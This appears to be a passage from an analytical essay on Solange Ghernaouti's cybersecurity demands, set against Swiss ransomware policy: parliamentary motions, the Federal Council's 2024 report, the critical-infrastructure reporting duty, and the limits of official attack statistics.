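Ghernaouti appeared on RTS on 6 December 2021 in an item about Parliament and cyberattacks, which Swiss politicians were already arguing about. That autumn, Johanna Gapany, a Liberal member of the upper chamber from Fribourg, had asked for federal protection to cover cantons, municipalities and smaller firms. Ten days after the broadcast, Edith Graf-Litscher of the lower chamber asked the government for a report on better protection against ransomware. The entry on Avis d'expert·e·s gives the broadcast's title and date but does not quote Ghernaouti, so it does not connect her with either request.

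In 2022 the news site Watson interviewed Ghernaouti about the attacks Switzerland should expect after its sanctions against Russia. The headline of *Cyber-attaques en Suisse sur des particuliers* quotes her answer that "nothing can be ruled out", even for private individuals. That forecast is hard to get wrong, and it contains no demands. Her blog at *Le Temps* may contain more detailed ones. The demands on record come mainly from her textbook, her essays and the 2015 interview, and few concern ransomware alone.

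### Demands on operators

Ghernaouti mainly asks operators to manage security better, but much of her advice is so general that any operator can claim to follow it. A hospital board that discusses cybersecurity once a year, for example, can say it treats security as a management matter. The NCSC's 24-hour deadline for critical patches is much easier to check.

One measure in her textbook is a contract that makes suppliers accept responsibility. An auditor, or anyone else with access to a town's contracts, can check for such a clause. Under the Information Security Act, in force since January 2024, federal bodies must similarly write the Act's requirements into their contracts with outside firms, according to the Conseil fédéral's answer to Graf-Litscher, *Mesures contre les attaques par rançongiciel* (2024). Parliament passed the Act in December 2020, and no source credits Ghernaouti with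 the rule. A clause also achieves little if nobody supervises the supplier, as federal offices learned from their experience with Xplain.

An audit in the canton of Vaud suggests that she is right to press managers, since better software would have done little about most of the failings it found. The cantonal Court of Auditors examined several offices that handle sensitive data, including those responsible for compulsory schooling and for vehicles. *Le Temps* reported the findings on 13 January 2022. The auditors found gaps in outsourcing contracts, inadequately protected emails, data kept indefinitely and weak control over who had access. A quarter of employees had fallen for a fake email in a recent phishing test. The court's president, Valérie Schwaar, nevertheless considered the computer architecture good.

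Her call for organisations to prepare to survive an attack could also be checkable, but only if it included a time limit. For example, a canton could require each hospital to show once a year that it can restore its patient records from backups within two days.

### Demands on the state

In the 2022 edition of her textbook, Ghernaouti asks the state for a national and international response to cybercrime. Switzerland already had one in a loose sense. It had been party to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, since 2012, and in 2021 it joined the Counter Ransomware Initiative, in which the EU and more than 30 states coordinate their policies. But the Federal Council concedes that prosecutions use enormous resources and rarely succeed, so her demand remains unmet if it means putting criminals at real risk of arrest.

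In 2015 Ghernaouti complained that Switzerland lacked resources. At the end of 2021 the NCSC had about 30 employees and about ten vacancies, according to Seydtaghia. That was a small office for a national task, although these figures don't show what the cantons, the army or the police were spending.

In her CyberCercle essay, Ghernaouti treats cybersecurity as a planetary emergency. As well as defence, she calls for digital restraint. This restraint would mean leaving some services off the network. A town could follow that advice by keeping a paper procedure, but people would have to agree on which projects a whole country should have dropped before they could check whether it had shown restraint.

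Her doubts about self-regulation by suppliers imply a need for some binding rules. Switzerland has adopted several for particular sectors. Since 1 July 2024, electricity producers and grid operators have had to meet security requirements based on a federal minimum standard, which contains 108 measures in 23 categories. The required level depends on the capacity of their systems. Ghernaouti had singled out the energy sector in her slides in October 2023, though this does not show that she influenced the rules.

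### The government's refusal

The Federal Council rejected Gapany's motion, a direct request for help, on the ground that administrations and smaller firms must defend themselves. This principle of subsidiarity has support in business. In its *Prise de position sur la réglementation concernant la gestion des cyberrisques* (2025), the Swiss business federation economiesuisse says that companies take responsibility while counting on the state for clear framework conditions.

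Seydtaghia asked five specialists what the authorities should do, but Ghernaouti was not one of them. Philippe Oechslin compared cyberattacks to burglaries, saying the police can give advice but residents have to fit solid doors and not leave their keys lying around. But he wanted the authorities to publish more about how intruders had broken into particular companies, so that others with the same set-up could protect themselves.

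The comparison works well for a company that skipped an update, but less well for one that was sold faulty software. Ghernaouti's complaint about software makers is roughly that they sell faulty products.

Other specialists went further. Christophe Gerber of ELCA Security proposed a hotline with a team that could visit victims, and thought the NCSC might be given powers to impose preventive measures. Marc Ruef of the security firm Scip wanted the NCSC to have more staff. Tobias Ellenberger of Oneconsult asked who was responsible for small municipalities and schools, which have tiny budgets but face the same threats as everyone else. Olga Baranova of CH++, a digital policy campaign group, wanted a duty to report larger attacks and incentives for victims not to pay ransoms. CH++ also wanted a dedicated state secretariat, which the government opposed.

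Nuria Gorrite, the Vaud minister, said the canton could not take control of municipalities' data to protect it, and that a permanent role for its five-person centre would need more money. The municipalities could ask the canton to do the work, pool their own resources or hire a private firm. All three would cost Rolle money, but pooling would let it share a specialist it could not afford alone.

### The ransomware report of 2024

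Graf-Litscher's request led to a 28-page report in November 2024, almost three years later. She had asked the government to consider binding rules on basic protection for organisations with a public-service task, a duty to report ransom payments and involve the authorities in negotiations, and a fuller exchange of information. The Conseil fédéral rejected the first two and accepted the third.

Its case against national rules is mainly constitutional. Without a constitutional basis, the Confederation cannot in principle supervise cantonal and municipal bodies or tell them how to secure their computers. So the canton of Vaud, not the Confederation, could compel Rolle to use two-factor authentication. If Ghernaouti's demand for a national response means uniform protection for every town hall, meeting it would require either a constitutional amendment or all 26 cantons acting together.

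According to the government, criminals set ransoms below what the victim would spend on repairs, so a company may save money by paying even though its payment finances attacks on others. Paying also doesn't guarantee that a victim will recover all its data. The report cites a 2023 survey by the security firm Sophos in which 58% of organisations recovered data after paying, but only 21% recovered all of it.

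A duty to disclose ransom payments would make secret deals harder and give the authorities figures on the scale of the problem. The government thought it would also burden victims during a crisis. If officials had to take part in negotiations, they would be helping to arrange payments while advising against them. Placing the duty on insurers and other intermediaries instead would spare victims, but victims could then turn to foreign firms outside the Swiss rules.

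The report treats a ban on ransom payments as the most drastic option. A ban could make Switzerland a less profitable target, but it could also ruin a company that had no other way to recover its data, or push it to pay in secret. Paying is generally legal, although the courts have not settled whether it can amount to money laundering or support for a criminal organisation. The government found no comparable country with a ban.

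The government chose to rely on voluntary exchanges with insurers, financial intermediaries and security firms. If these prove inadequate, it may consider requiring those businesses to file anonymous reports. The government and Ghernaouti probably disagree most on this point, since she doubts that goodwill is enough. The report sets no date or threshold for deciding that the voluntary approach has failed, so the government's promise is about as hard to check as some of her demands.

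Cooperation within sectors has gone further. The NCSC helped set up a cybersecurity centre for the financial sector, and similar projects were under way in other sectors in late 2024. Swiss hospitals have founded their own joint cybersecurity centre. Sharing warnings about flaws makes obvious sense for hospitals that run the same information systems. The idea fits Ghernaouti's concern about health services, but no source credits her with it.

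### The reporting duty

The proposal for a reporting duty predates her 2021 appearance. Année politique suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, lists a parliamentary request on the subject whose number, 17.3475, dates it to 2017. According to the government's message to Parliament, the Federal Council ordered the drafting of a law on 11 December 2020, almost a year before the broadcast. It opened the consultation on 12 January 2022, the day before Baranova's call for such a duty appeared in *Le Temps*. Parliament adopted the amendment in September 2023.

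The law applies to hospitals on the cantonal lists, energy and water suppliers, banks, transport companies, and public administrations down to municipal level, among others. The accompanying ordinance sets exceptions. The law does not list ordinary medical practices, such as those in Neuchâtel whose patient data was stolen. The 24-hour deadline applies to any attack that threatens an operator's work, leaks or alters data, or involves blackmail, so it covers ransomware attacks.

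Fines of up to 100,000 francs have been possible since 1 October 2025. The NCSC first contacts an operator that seems to have failed to report and sets a deadline. Only someone who deliberately ignores a formal order risks a fine.

OFCS's *Commentaires concernant l’ordonnance sur la cybersécurité* lists the duty's purposes as a better overview of attacks, support for victims and timely warnings to other operators. The duty does not oblige anyone to install a patch or keep a backup, so a municipality can comply fully and remain as easy to attack as before.

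Parliament also decided against a duty to report vulnerabilities, which are flaws that may not have been exploited yet. economiesuisse welcomed this in *Loi sur la sécurité de l’information* (2023), saying that such reports would not improve security. That seems too categorical, because a flaw in one hospital's software is often present in another's, and a warning is most useful before an attack. However, the NCSC alerted more than 2,000 Swiss companies to critical flaws in 2022 without such a duty. For anyone who attributes much of the problem to the products, as Ghernaouti does, the lack of this duty matters more than the size of the fine.

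### What the numbers count

The official figures on ransomware come from several counts with different rules.

| Period | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | Ransomware reports to the NCSC | 76 |
| January–June 2023 | Ransomware reports to the NCSC | 64 |
| All of 2023 | Ransomware reports to the NCSC | about 100 |
| April–September 2025 | Reports under the new duty, all kinds of attack | 164 |
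| April–September 2025 | Ransomware among those 164 | about 20 |
| October 2025 | Attacks on companies by one ransomware group | 4–5 a week |
| July–December 2025 | Ransomware reports to the NCSC, voluntary or mandatory | 57 |

Even the first two rows need careful reading. The total fell, but reports from companies rose from 49 to 56, while those from private individuals dropped from 27 to 8 (NCSC, 2023). For the first half of 2024, OFCS noted a slight fall in the number of companies reporting ransomware. Reporting was not compulsory at the time, and the government assumed that many successful attacks went unreported.

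Operators of critical infrastructure filed the 164 reports, and ransomware accounted for 12.4% of them, or about 20 cases in 26 weeks. The percentage may rest on a slightly different total, since no whole number out of 164 gives exactly 12.4%. All these reports arrived before fines were possible, and some operators may not yet have known about the duty to report or taken it seriously.

The October figure covers a different population. economiesuisse's *Cybercriminalité* (2025) relays a warning from the federal authorities about a single group, almost certainly Akira, which dominated the NCSC's ransomware reports in that half-year. Its victims were companies of every size, most of which have no duty to report to the NCSC. A furniture maker attacked by Akira would therefore be in the October figure but not among the 164. The October figure also excludes victims of other gangs, such as a hospital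 that would be among the 164. An electricity company attacked by Akira could be in both, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

The group had hit more than 200 companies since 2023, or one or two a week, so four or five a week was a sharp acceleration. Over half a year, that pace would produce between 104 and 130 attacks, yet OFCS (2026) counted only 57 ransomware reports from all groups in the second half of 2025. The surge may have been short, or many victims may have gone to the police without telling the NCSC. The total of 57 is also close to the number of company reports in early 2023, which is a reason not to treat the October warning as proof of a lasting rise.

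OFCS (2025) argues that aiming for resilience often makes more sense than aiming for security, because a resilient organisation can accept some risks as long as they stay within what it can withstand. Counting attacks does not measure that limit, so resilience would need a different kind of measurement. The government's 2024 report lists some of the missing information, including how many systems an attack affected, how long operations stopped, what the damage cost and how much data the attackers compromised. Without the length of the stoppage, a hospital that was back to normal by the afternoon counts the same as one that worked on paper for three weeks.
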